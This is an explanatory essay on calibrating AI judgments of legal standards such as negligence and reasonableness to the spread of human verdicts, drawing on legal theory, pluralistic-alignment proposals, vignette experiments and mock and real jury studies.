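# Using disagreement among judges and juries to calibrate AI judgments of reasonableness

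## Open-textured standards and what it means to calibrate a model to them

Courts often have to decide whether someone acted reasonably, took enough care or dealt in good faith. No statute lists all the conduct that passes or fails these tests, and people who apply them to identical facts often disagree. Researchers can measure this disagreement by giving many people the same case and counting the verdicts. These counts now interest people who build and study large language models, because users and companies ask models such questions. A model could give a single verdict, or it could reproduce or report the human spread, meaning how much people's judgments of the same case differ.

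In a hypothetical case, a bottle breaks in a shop, the staff leave the spill on the floor for ten minutes, and a customer slips. One hundred jurors hear the same facts separately. Sixty find the shop negligent and forty do not.

### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, states its conditions exactly. A standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, requires judgment to apply. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) gives a ban on driving at excessively high speeds in bad weather as an example of a standard. Many laws mix the two. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) cites the drink-driving laws of many American states, under which a court must find that a driver above a fixed blood-alcohol level was intoxicated, but weighs the evidence case by case for a driver below it.

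Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. In 1856 an English judge defined it as failing to do what a reasonable man would do, or doing what he would not. Reasonableness is a broader test, which courts also use to decide what the words of a contract meant or whether a frightened defendant had grounds for fear. Good faith means honesty and fair dealing, especially between parties to a contract, so it concerns what people believed and intended as well as what they did.

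The best-known argument against writing more rules instead of using standards comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961). General words have plain cases and doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this open texture, a phrase from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who meant something rather different by it. On Hart's account, lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. The council that banned vehicles never weighed quiet in the park against the pleasure of children in toy cars. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* points out that Hart counted this openness as an advantage,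 since it lets people interpret a rule sensibly in situations its authors never imagined.

Hart treats reasonable care as a separate technique from the park rule, a "variable standard" for fields in which lawmakers cannot identify any class of acts to require or forbid. Killing, by contrast, can be governed by a rule with a handful of exceptions, because so few circumstances outweigh it. Under a variable standard, people must weigh the harm a precaution would prevent against the other interests it would sacrifice, and they may learn only afterwards, from a court, that they struck the balance wrongly. In the shop, they must weigh a customer's broken hip against pulling a cashier away from a queue. The forty jurors who excuse the shop may simply weigh those two things differently from the other jurors, without being confused about the meaning of a word.

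Hart allows that even very general standards have indisputable cases, and Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that vagueness can't be eliminated from law but leaves only some of its requirements indeterminate. Presumably few jurors would disagree about a shop that mops up a spill within ten seconds, or one that leaves it for three hours while staff step over it. Rane goes further and takes the small number of disputes that reach court as a sign that people mostly share an understanding of what is reasonable. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because legal costs and insurance also keep disputes out of court.

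### Who applies the standards

Juries often decide American negligence trials, while a judge alone decides most English civil cases. Courts in both countries treat what a reasonable person would have done as a question of fact. The legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person* that the generalisations behind such a finding therefore do not enter the law, and later courts need not follow them. He calls this passing the buck from law to "ordinary" standards of justification.

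Gardner draws his argument for the practice from Aristotle. Any rule covers too much or too little, relative to the reasons for having it, and sometimes so many reasons bear on a matter that no rule can do them justice. Lawmakers then do better to let someone weigh the reasons directly, but the standard becomes only as good as the people who apply it. Gardner cites Mayo Moran's work on accident cases, in which courts often excused boys who gave in to the temptation of dangerous play and rarely considered that excuse for girls. Disagreement among theorists over whether the reasonable person is an average person or an ideal one adds to the problem.

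Appeal courts mostly let a jury's findings of this kind stand. They ask whether a properly instructed jury could reasonably have reached the verdict, not whether they would have reached it themselves. English judges reviewing the decisions of public bodies similarly ask whether any reasonable authority could have decided as this one did. Gardner reads that test as allowing the authority to choose among several justified courses, but not to choose an unjustified one. By the same logic, a verdict for the customer and a verdict for the shop could both survive appeal on identical facts, so the split among the hundred jurors does not prove that anyone made a legal mistake.

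### Where language models meet them

Users bring models everyday versions of the shop case, such as a quarrel with a landlord, and ask who was being unreasonable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which models gave confident but inconsistent advice that affected users' own judgments.

Developers also have models grade other models' outputs against written principles, then train on the grades. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that a principle such as "uphold fairness" can come with only a few short scenarios as guidance. AI graders, like jurors, can disagree about what such a principle requires.

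Agents, models that act on someone's behalf, have to apply standards whenever their instructions don't settle what to do. Nay imagines a driver who strictly obeys the speed limit and gets a dying passenger to hospital too late. An agent told to drive reasonably would have to recognize an exception to the limit. Companies can also be bound by what their systems say. Rane reports that a Canadian tribunal held an airline to information its chatbot had made up, because customers had reasonably believed it.

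Courts are the least settled setting. Kolt and colleagues list judicial decision-making among the tasks people now use models for, with varying reliability, but they cite research on models as judges, which provides little evidence of how often real courts consult a model.

### Proposals to borrow from law

Several legal scholars think that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values, should draw directly on law. Kolt and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Developers could make the content of the law a target for a model's behaviour, so that a model selling a product would not do what would be fraud if a human seller did it. They could teach models the methods lawyers use to interpret texts. Or they could copy legal structures, such as the law of agency, which determines how much authority a person gives to someone acting for them. These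 scholars treat compliance with the law as a minimum for good behaviour. They are interested in standards mainly as a way to handle conflicts between values. Courts have balancing tests and proportionality analysis for this purpose, while the 2023 version of the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models contained conflicting values and little guidance on resolving them.

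Nay's proposal centers on standards. For people, rules take more work to write than standards but are easier to follow, since anyone acting under a standard must guess what a court will later say. Nay argues that with AI, the work would shift to developers, who would need extensive training and testing to instil a standard, but the model could then easily apply it to situations that nobody had listed. Nay calls standards "modular, reusable abstractions" and offers fiduciary duty as a good example, such as a financial adviser's duty to serve the client's interests in situations their contract doesn't cover. Developers would train the model on past applications of the standard by judges and regulators.

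Nay also argues that surveys and hand-labelled examples are less suitable for this purpose because they lack an authoritative way of combining people's preferences, whereas a legal dispute ends in a resolution that anyone can verify. This argument is stronger for questions that courts settle in published opinions than for negligence. If Gardner is right that a finding of reasonableness is a finding of fact, much of what the standard requires in practice never reaches the law reports, and juries don't give reasons for their verdicts anyway. A single verdict against a shop also doesn't show whether another jury would have agreed. A survey of a hundred jurors would show how they split, though it has no legal authority.

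In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Nicholas Caputo, who works on AI governance at Oxford, starts by comparing judges to models. A judge facing a new case, perhaps a slip-and-fall claim like the one in the shop, extends the pattern of earlier decisions to the new facts, much as a model extends patterns in its training data. Where precedent supports several answers equally well, the judge must choose among them by appeal to justice, policy or principle, and alignment has to give models a comparable way to choose. A shorter paper, *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo 2024), proposes a procedure in which a person picks a principle they might endorse, a language model generates concrete applications of it, and the person marks those that match what they meant. Researchers could then look for cases on which people agree despite holding different principles, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein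 calls incompletely theorized agreements.

This proposal comes closer than the others to collecting human judgments case by case, though Caputo is looking more for agreement than for disagreement. Caputo also concedes that models may tend to generate examples near the core meaning of a word, where people already agree. The procedure would then be most likely to miss the cases that reveal disagreement. Caputo had not yet tested the procedure.

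### Three forms of pluralism

Kolt and colleagues leave open how legal alignment should cope with the law's indeterminacy. They suggest that precedent and methods of interpretation help only in part. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could handle the disagreement that remains.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model has it if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Asked about the spill, such a model would present the case for negligence and the case against it. This approach risks false balance, since the model could give a view held by four jurors as much space as one held by forty.

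Under steerable pluralism, the model judges from a viewpoint that someone has specified. If told to judge as a safety inspector or a small shopkeeper would, it gives the verdict that follows from that viewpoint. Someone still has to decide which viewpoints to allow, and a broad label like "shopkeeper" invites stereotypes because shopkeepers differ among themselves.

Distributional pluralism concerns frequencies. The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

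P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where x is the question, y an answer, g the chosen group, P_M the model's probability of giving the answer and P_H the share of people in the group who give it. For the spill, P_H(negligent) is 0.6, and P_H over both verdicts is the reference distribution, the set of human shares that serves as the model's target. The g matters: without a named group there is no share to match. Sorensen and colleagues see two further drawbacks. A model that copies frequencies will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and some uses, such as customer support, call for tightly controlled behaviour instead of variety.

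Most research has studied the steerable and distributional forms of pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work public by mid-October 2026 and found 29 papers that specified both a form of pluralism and a human group to measure it against. They listed 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton, with some papers counted more than once.

### Two meanings of calibration

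Sorensen and colleagues call a distributionally pluralistic model "well-calibrated" to its population, but forecasters use the word differently. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 60 per cent of the days when she gives a 60 per cent chance of rain. She states that probability each day rather than predicting rain on 60 per cent of those days and sunshine on the rest. Both uses compare probabilities with observed frequencies, but they require different behaviour from a model.

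If 60 in 100 jurors would find the shop negligent, a model with calibrated forecasts predicts about that share when asked how many would do so. A model with calibrated answers, asked 100 separate times whether the shop was negligent, answers yes about 60 times. A model can have either ability without the other. It might find the shop negligent every time yet correctly predict that four in ten jurors would disagree, or it might divide its own verdicts 60 to 40 yet wrongly predict that nearly all jurors would side with the customer.

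If a model gives calibrated answers, finding negligence 60 per cent of the time, two customers who ask it about the spill have a 48 per cent chance of hearing opposite verdicts (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and neither would learn from a single reply that the case was close. Kolt and colleagues warn that this kind of randomness in models could make high-stakes decisions more arbitrary. With calibrated forecasts, both customers hear the same number. Forecasts also fit the remedy that Sorensen and colleagues suggest for false balance, which is to state how much support each answer has. But a forecast that 60 per cent of jurors would find negligence doesn't settle whether the shop was negligent, nor does it mean that the shop was negligent with probability 0.6. An agent that must either stop to mop the floor or carry on would need some further principle to act on the percentage.

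Both kinds of calibration depend on knowing the human share, which researchers can only estimate, as Wu and Bodhwani stress. If the hundred jurors were a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent.

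## What vignette studies show about how lay people judge reasonableness and good faith

In a vignette study, researchers give people short written cases, vary the details at random and compare the answers. Legal scholars and psychologists have run several such studies on reasonableness. Most of these researchers wanted to settle an old argument about what the word means rather than measure how much people disagree, which limits how much a developer can learn from their results.

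### Average, ideal or in between

On the statistical account, reasonable care is the care that people usually take. Lawyers often attribute this view to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, although Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, thinks Holmes had in mind the habits of prudent people rather than of everyone. A juror who held the statistical view would ask how long shops normally leave a spill on the floor, and would accept ten minutes as reasonable if most shops take fifteen.

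A purely statistical standard of reasonableness would excuse carelessness common to a whole trade. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case about tugboats without reliable radios, the defendant pointed to common practice. Judge Learned Hand replied that some precautions are so pressing that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A statistical standard would also excuse acts that stem from racist beliefs, wherever enough people hold those beliefs.

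On the prescriptive account, reasonable care is the care that people ought to take. Its supporters disagree about where the "ought" comes from. Some appeal to community values or to virtue, and Gardner appeals to justification. The best-known version is economic, and it also goes back to Hand. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution for which

B < PL,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an injury without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that mopping at once costs the shop $2 of a cashier's time, and that waiting adds a one in 10,000 chance of a $50,000 injury. Then PL is $5 and the shop should have mopped.

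This account fits some areas of law badly. A defendant who kills under reasonable provocation may be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder, yet an ideal person would not kill. In disputes over advertisements, courts ask whether a reasonable consumer would be misled by the claim, and some require a survey showing that real consumers are.

Tobia therefore defends a hybrid account, which the legal scholar Benjamin Zipursky had sketched earlier. On this account, reasonableness depends on both what people do and what they should do, with no fixed weight for either. If shops usually take fifteen minutes to clear a spill and ideally would take two, the reasonable time lies somewhere in between.

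### Asking people for quantities

The three accounts make different predictions when the average differs from the ideal, and Tobia used this to test them. He took the method from the psychologists Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, who had found that the amount of television people call "normal" falls between the amount they think average and the amount they think ideal. Tobia recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them enter numbers rather than judge stories.

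In the first experiment, 48 people said what quantity would be reasonable for each of 20 everyday things, such as lies told in a week. Tobia compared their mean answers with the averages and ideals that Bear and Knobe had collected. In the second, 59 people answered the same questions after reading a passage that asked them to imagine themselves on a jury. Tobia reports that the mean answer fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 things in the first experiment (the published means give 16) and for 18 in the second.

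The third experiment moved to 13 quantities from real legal questions. Tobia divided 217 people into four groups, which estimated the average, the ideal, the reasonable or the "legally reasonable" quantity. Only the last group read the passage about juries. Their mean answers for four of the items were:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
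| Interest rate on a loan (%) | 9.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Days to accept a business contract | 14.7 | 10.5 | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| Hours to reflect on a risky business offer | 17.8 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 33.3 |

The ten-week figure for trial delay in Tobia's abstract comes from the legally reasonable group. In both groups that judged reasonableness, 11 of the 13 means fell between the average and the ideal. The business offer was an exception because people thought it reasonable to reflect on it for even longer than the ideal.

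Tobia also tested whether averages and ideals together predicted the mean judgments of what is reasonable better than either did alone. The evidence favored the combined model by a factor of more than 1,000 in every comparison but one. When people judged plain "reasonable" quantities for the 13 legal items, it favored the combined model over ideals alone by a factor of only about two. Tobia chose the legal items because he expected their averages and ideals to differ, so the results don't show how often the two differ in ordinary disputes.

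Tobia published the means without any measure of spread, and dropped answers more than three standard deviations from the mean. The missing spread matters for the hybrid account and for anyone who wants a reference distribution. If everyone in a group had answered that 11 weeks is a reasonable wait for trial, the mean would be 11. The mean would also be 11 if 40 per cent had answered 17 weeks, which is about the average, and 60 per cent had answered 7, which is about the ideal (0.4 × 17 + 0.6 × 7), although nobody had given an answer in between. If people treat their figure as a limit, everyone in the first group would find a 12-week delay unreasonable, while 40 per cent of the second would accept it.

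Tobia considers one rival explanation, that each person averages several possible ideals. He rejects it because answers about what is reasonable would then fall on both sides of the ideal, whereas they nearly always fell on the side of the average. But the same pattern would appear if some people reported the average and others reported the ideal, and only the individual answers could rule this out.

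### Asking people for verdicts

Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, came closer to what a jury does. He gave 99 people four negligence cases and a standard Delaware jury instruction, and asked for a verdict in each case. In one, a trucking company had bought chemical tankers without reinforced sides. A motorist's tire burst, his car hit a tanker, and the explosion severely burned him.

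Jaeger varied two facts in each case. Participants learned that either 10 or 90 per cent of companies in the same position would have taken the precaution, and that it would have cost either less or more than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the tanker case, reinforced sides would have saved other people an expected $50,000 and cost the company either $25,000 or $75,000.

Common practice had a large effect. Participants found negligence in 49 per cent of cases when few companies would have taken the precaution and in 77 per cent when most would have. Cost had little effect. Participants found negligence in 66 per cent of cases when the precaution was worth its price and in 60 per cent when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. Jaeger repeated the experiment with 111 new participants, making the precaution cost either a ninth of the expected harm or nine times as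 much. They found negligence in 67 and 68 per cent of cases, respectively. Common practice still had an effect, raising findings of negligence from 59 to 77 per cent.

Jaeger concludes that lay people understand the reasonable person more through what others do than through costs and benefits. The evidence about common practice is strong, but the evidence about costs is narrower because Jaeger tested whether people respond to an explicit calculation in dollars. He cites an older experiment by Edward Green, about a child who fell into an unattended swimming pool, in which several of the factors in Hand's formula did affect verdicts. People may care how dangerous something is and how easily someone could have prevented it, yet not accept that a calculation decides the matter. Jaeger also acknowledges that real jurors seldom hear facts about common practice or costs stated so plainly.

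Some participants seem to have used neither test. In the first experiment, 42 per cent found negligence even when only one company in ten would have taken the precaution and it would have cost more than it saved. Jaeger suggests that some of them were applying something close to strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it, even if they were careful. Participants had received an instruction that an accident alone does not prove negligence.

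Two further experiments tested how people judge negligence when they know how many others would have taken a precaution. If the reasonable person is average, verdicts of negligence should rise sharply once about half of people would have taken the precaution. If the reasonable person is one of the more careful members of the community, which Jaeger calls the aspirational view, the rise should come much earlier, at perhaps 10 per cent. Sixty people judged companies and another 53 judged individuals, such as a driver who failed to see a man lying in the road.

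| Share of others who would have avoided the harm | Company found negligent | Individual found negligent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | 28% |
| 10% | 57% | 28% |
| 25% | 58% | 38% |
| 50% | 73% | 45% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% |

Neither column has a clear jump at the predicted point. Jaeger thinks the relationship may be roughly a straight line. A gradual rise could mean that each person gives common practice some weight, or that different people have sharp thresholds in different places. Individual participants' verdicts offer some evidence that people differ. In the company cases, ten of the 60 participants followed an aspirational pattern and five followed an average one. In the cases against individuals, four of the 53 followed an aspirational pattern and 18 an average one. The remaining participants in both groups fitted neither pattern.

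Unlike Tobia, Jaeger published the spread of people's answers. He combined each person's verdict and confidence into a score from 0 (certain that the defendant was not negligent) to 21 (certain that the defendant was negligent). In the first experiment, the mean score was 10.3 when few companies would have taken the precaution and 15.3 when most would have. The standard deviations were 6.0 and 5.7, both larger than the 5-point difference between the means. These figures understate disagreement about a single case, because each person's score is an average over two cases. When Jaeger looked only at the first case each person judged, the standard deviations rose to 8.4 and 7.5.

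### The word and the imagined person

Baumgartner and Kneer (2023), in *The meaning of ‘reasonable’*, challenge the hybrid account with evidence about language. They collected Reddit comments that joined two adjectives with "and", as in "reasonable and careful". People tend to pair words of praise with other words of praise, and neutral words with neutral ones, so an adjective's partners help indicate whether it expresses a judgment. Baumgartner and Kneer trained a classifier on 44 adjectives that earlier researchers had sorted into three classes. Descriptive words like "wooden" carry no judgment. Value-associated words like "sunny" often suggest one, though the context can cancel it. Evaluative words like "cruel" have a judgment built into their meaning.

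The classifier labelled 53 per cent of the uses of "reasonable" as evaluative, 30 per cent as value-associated and 17 per cent as descriptive, but it labelled "ordinary" and "average" as descriptive in about 84 per cent of uses. Baumgartner and Kneer think this supports the prescriptive account. The difference also suggests a problem for courts, since many jury instructions explain reasonable care as "ordinary" care.

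How much this counts against the hybrid account depends on what the account implies about words. Baumgartner and Kneer assume that a hybrid word would be value-associated, but they admit that on a stronger reading it could be evaluative with some descriptive content, which would fit their result. The classifier's 91 per cent accuracy is limited evidence that it handled "reasonable" correctly. Baumgartner and Kneer split the comments at random, so the test comments contained the same adjectives as the training comments, but "reasonable" was new to the classifier. It also put "prudent" mostly among the descriptive words and "unreasonable" in a different class from "reasonable", which looks odd. In any case, people can use a word to praise conduct and still look to common practice when deciding whether conduct deserves the praise. The percentages describe uses of a word, so they don't measure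 how many people would find a given shop negligent.

In *How to make a reasonable person*, the psychologists Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg studied what people picture when they compare a defendant with a reasonable person. They wrote 11 stories and listed 15 features of each defendant, covering demographics, dispositions and actions. In one story, Nadia, whose husband has beaten her before, shoots him when he comes home drunk and attacks her. She is also 34, red-haired and a software engineer. One group of 150 participants rated how relevant, controllable and normal each feature was. Another 200 judged the cases.

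People selected 59 per cent of the defendant's features when asked which ones a reasonable person in the same situation would share. A separate group, asked which ones a reasonable person would not have, selected only 6 per cent, nearly all of them actions. In Nadia's case, the main one was her failure to seek help after an earlier visit to the emergency room. People mostly kept what was normal and changed what was abnormal and within the defendant's control. This fits the hybrid account fairly well, if Bear and Knobe are right that "normal" mixes the average with the ideal. It also suggests that people start from the defendant and correct a few things, leaving much about the reasonable person unspecified.

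The same study has the clearest example of a mean that obscures disagreement. Wu and colleagues asked another group how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100, that a juror should imagine a reasonable person with one of the defendant's own traits, such as a reasonable woman in Nadia's case. Many answers were near the two ends of the scale, although the mean was 55 for demographic traits and 52 for dispositions. A generic reasonable person had broader support, with a mean of 68.

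Wu and colleagues do not establish what causes the split. Most people may agree that Nadia's sex matters and her red hair does not, in which case they disagree much less than the pooled answers suggest. Or some people may want to tailor the standard to the defendant while others refuse, in which case two jurors who hear the same evidence could judge Nadia by different standards. The data are public, so other researchers could check which explanation is right.

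### Consent, hidden fees and good faith

Lay people depart from legal textbooks on several open standards, including reasonableness. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, describes findings on two others from human studies that he later repeated with language models. One is consent given under deception. People think a lie about the essential nature of a transaction undermines consent more than a lie about some other fact that matters to the decision, even though they judge that the other lie affects the deceived person more. For example, a seller might lie about the nature of the transaction by calling a sale contract a receipt to get a buyer to sign it, or might lie about a car's accident history to someone who knows they are buying a car.

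The other finding is that ordinary people judge fees hidden in a contract's terms to be more enforceable than fair. Arbel calls this lay contract formalism and reports that legal professionals judge such fees differently. His summary gives the direction of both findings but not how much the answers varied.

Both show that people's answers depend heavily on the exact question. A customer might say that a hidden fee is unfair but that she still has to pay it. A developer who used survey answers about fairness as a target for questions about enforceability would train the model towards the wrong distribution, even if the survey sampled people carefully.

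None of these experiments measured judgments of good faith. The study of hidden fees comes closest, since it measured judgments of fairness, and some of Tobia's items concern contracts. But how long a buyer may take to return a product is a different question from whether the seller honestly meant to honor the refund policy. Judgments about someone's intentions may not vary by the same amount, and common practice may not influence them in the same way.

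### Why means make a poor target

Researchers who compare means treat differences between people as noise that obscures the effect of whatever the experiment varied. Dropping extreme answers and averaging each person's scores over several cases both reduce that noise. But someone building a reference distribution wants to measure those differences, and these steps remove some of them.

Pooling cases also hides how much people disagreed about each one. Jaeger's 42 per cent combines verdicts on tankers, computer monitors, damp hay and a baldness treatment. A pooled share near one half could mean that people split evenly over every case, or that nearly everyone condemned two of the companies and excused the other two. A model that used the pooled rate for every case would do well in the first situation and badly in the second.

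Separating the cases leaves few people in each. Jaeger's first experiment had four cases and four combinations of facts, so only about 25 people judged each version of a case. If 15 of them found negligence, the true share could plausibly lie between about 40 and nearly 80 per cent. In the company cases with five levels of common practice, the number per version falls to about 12. Jaeger could still detect the effect of common practice by combining all the cases that shared a level of it, but the samples are too small to estimate how people divide over the tankers.

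The researchers chose their cases to test theories, so the cases are not a fair sample of disputes. Tobia looked for questions on which the average and the ideal would differ, and Jaeger set common practice at extremes so that its effect would show. These choices are sensible for that purpose, but they partly determine how much disagreement the studies find.

The direction of the effects carries over better. A developer could check whether a model finds negligence more often when a larger share of people would have taken the precaution, and whether its verdicts stay mostly the same when a worked cost calculation is added. A model could pass both checks and still be far too confident in each case. To estimate what share of people would reach each verdict, researchers would need to have hundreds of people judge each version of a case, ask them the same question the model will be asked, and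 publish every answer.

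## How often jurors, juries and judges disagree about the same case

A mock trial from the 1990s comes close to having hundreds of people judge one case. For *Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages*, Diamond, Saks and Landsman (1998) paid 1,042 adults eligible for jury service in Cook County, Illinois, $100 each to watch a trial on video and decide it. In the trial, performed by actors, a plasterer blamed his lung disease on a fireproofing material containing beryllium, a toxic metal, while the manufacturer blamed his smoking. Each juror gave a verdict before discussing the case with anyone. 51 per cent sided with the plasterer, so two jurors picked at random would be about as likely to disagree as to agree.

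Diamond and colleagues deliberately made the case ambiguous, so the 51 per cent doesn't show how much people disagree over ordinary claims. Boyd's claim was also for product liability, which resembles negligence but is often a form of strict liability. Even so, the jurors saw a full trial with opposing medical experts, and there were enough jurors to estimate the overall share to within about three percentage points.

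That share combines several versions of the trial. In a version where Boyd's case was weaker, builders had used the material at only 10 per cent of his job sites, and he smoked two packs a day even after falling ill. In that version, 46 per cent of jurors found for him. The figure rose to 57 per cent in a stronger version, where builders had used the material at 30 per cent of the sites and Boyd had smoked lightly and quit at the first sign of trouble.

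Another change had a slightly larger effect, though it should not have affected liability. Some jurors heard evidence about punitive damages, money that a defendant pays as punishment, during the main trial. This evidence covered the company's wealth and its suppression of early warnings about the material. Of these jurors, 55 per cent found for Boyd, compared with 43 per cent of those who would hear the evidence only if they found the company liable. Similarly, including a fact that bears only on punishment in a survey's case summary may change how many people find fault.

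Jurors' backgrounds helped only a little in predicting their verdicts. Women found for Boyd more often than men (55 per cent against 47), minority jurors more often than white jurors (63 against 46), and people with no more than a high school education more often than college graduates (59 against 42). But ten background characteristics together explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in verdicts. Nine attitudes explained about 12 per cent, and the best single predictor was whether a juror thought successful plaintiffs generally receive too much money or too little. Using all the significant predictors, including the version of the trial, the researchers could predict 67 per cent of verdicts, compared with about 50 per cent for a coin toss. Much of the disagreement was therefore between people who gave similar answers on the questionnaire.

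### First ballots, verdicts and hung juries

A real jury returns one verdict, which hides how its members would have voted alone. Researchers can try to recover those votes by questioning jurors afterwards. Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues did this in *Are Hung Juries a Problem?* (2002), a study for the National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation, which collected questionnaires from judges, lawyers and jurors in nearly 400 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C.

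Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analysed the answers of almost 3,500 of these jurors. When a large majority, such as eight of twelve, favored conviction on the first ballot, the jury convicted 89 per cent of the time, and when a large majority favored acquittal, it acquitted 87 per cent of the time. This matches older research summarised in *Jury Research in America*, in which the first-ballot majority won in about 90 per cent of cases. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who carried out the first large study of American juries, concluded in *The American Jury* (1966) that discussion mostly confirms an outcome that is already settled.

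Waters and Hans think deliberation matters more than that. Of the jurors they studied, 62 per cent said they changed their minds at least once during the case, and 24 per cent did so while deliberating. Both findings can be true if most jurors who change their minds join the majority. Deliberation also settled most close cases, with 80 per cent of juries that began almost evenly divided reaching a verdict.

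Some jurors went along with verdicts they disagreed with. Jurors reported on a questionnaire what they would have decided as a "one-person jury". By the most cautious count, 351 jurors, or 10 per cent, preferred a different outcome from the one their jury reached, and 38 per cent of juries had at least one such member. (The article's abstract gives the figure as over a third of jurors, but the article's own counts show that this is the share of juries.) Of these 351 jurors, 269 had gone along with the majority and 82 had hung the jury. Under other definitions of the jury's verdict, the share of juries with at least one member who disagreed is as high as 54 per cent.

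These figures are uncertain because jurors answered after the trial and may have misremembered. Waters and Hans also acknowledge that some jurors may have thought the question was about their views before deliberation. Dissenters rated the law in the case as less fair than other jurors did, which suggests that some of them objected to the law as well as to the reading of the evidence. But dissenters may also have rated everything about the trial more harshly because they had just lost an argument.

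The rate of hung juries is an even worse measure of individual disagreement. Only about 6 per cent of criminal juries in American state courts, and 2 to 3 per cent in federal courts, fail to reach a verdict. The rate can be low even when jurors initially disagree a great deal, because most evenly divided juries eventually reach a verdict. The rate also depends on which side the minority takes. Jurors who privately favored acquittal when the majority favored conviction held out and hung the jury 35 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for those who favored conviction when the majority favored acquittal.

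Disagreement among jurors also varies by location. In *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials* (2004), Garvey, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues studied first ballots in the same trials. In Washington, African-American jurors were less likely than white jurors to vote to convict minority defendants on drug charges. This difference did not appear in the other three places, and in Washington it had disappeared by the final ballot. A developer who collected only final votes would miss the disagreement, and one who pooled the four courts could miss it too.

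All of these jurors were deciding felony charges. "Beyond reasonable doubt" is open to interpretation, but the jurors applied it mainly to whether a defendant had committed a crime, not to whether someone had taken enough care. The data show how group discussion hides disagreement, but not how much disagreement a negligence case would produce.

In the Boyd experiment, Diamond and colleagues put 720 of their jurors into 120 civil juries of six. Individual jurors had split almost evenly on whether Boyd should win, but the comparison of damages before and after deliberation covers only 24 juries that found for him and awarded him money. If those were nearly all the juries that did so, about half of jurors but only about one fifth of juries sided with Boyd. The article does not report how the 120 juries decided liability, and some may have deadlocked or dropped out of the comparison for other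 reasons. Still, a developer has to decide whether to calibrate an AI to the views of individual jurors or to the verdicts of juries, because the two may differ greatly.

### Agreement on blame, disagreement on dollars

Jurors disagree much more when they have to name a sum of money. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, asked 899 people eligible for jury service to judge product liability cases. Participants largely agreed about how outrageous each company's conduct was and how severely it deserved punishment, but not about how much the company should pay.

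Jurors' dollar awards are more erratic than their ratings because a rating scale has a top and a bottom, which give people some idea of what a high rating means, while dollars have no upper limit. Two jurors might both think that a company deserves severe punishment, while one considers $500,000 severe and the other $50 million. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports that other research on scales without a limit has found similarly erratic answers. It also reports that awards depended heavily on the size of the firm and on how badly the plaintiff was hurt.

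Sunstein and colleagues found more agreement about how to rank the cases by outrage than about the outrage ratings themselves. Two jurors could rank ten shops identically, from least to most careless, and still reach different verdicts on some of them because they draw the line for negligence in different places.

The researchers also used individuals' answers to estimate what hypothetical all-white, all-black, all-rich and all-poor juries would decide, and reported that these juries would rank the cases similarly. As with any average, similar results for two groups do not show that the people in either group agreed with one another. Sunstein and colleagues warn that the consensus may not extend beyond product liability to subjects such as sexual harassment. Exxon, which was then contesting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for the study, though they state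 that it bears no responsibility for their conclusions.

The Boyd trial shows a similar contrast between kinds of award. Witnesses gave jurors figures for his medical costs and lost wages but, as usual, no evidence of what his pain and suffering was worth. Among jurors who found the company liable, the standard deviation was 75 per cent of the average award for economic losses and 154 per cent of the average award for pain and suffering. The researchers calculated both figures after reducing the most extreme 3 per cent of awards. None of the background characteristics or attitudes that helped to predict verdicts on liability consistently predicted the awards.

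Some jurors heard Boyd's lawyer ask for $250,000 for pain and suffering, without any supporting evidence. None of them awarded more than $1 million, whereas 5 per cent of the other jurors did. Diamond and colleagues counted every award above $1 million as $1 million. The average award was then about $149,000 among jurors who heard the request and $226,000 among those who did not. The spread of answers to a question about money therefore depends partly on whether the question suggests a number.

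Deliberation brought the awards closer together in relative terms but also raised them. For the 24 juries in the comparison, pain and suffering awards averaged about $292,000 among individual jurors, again after trimming, and $486,000 among juries. The standard deviation fell from 179 to 147 per cent of the average for pain and suffering, but only from 84 to 78 per cent for economic losses.

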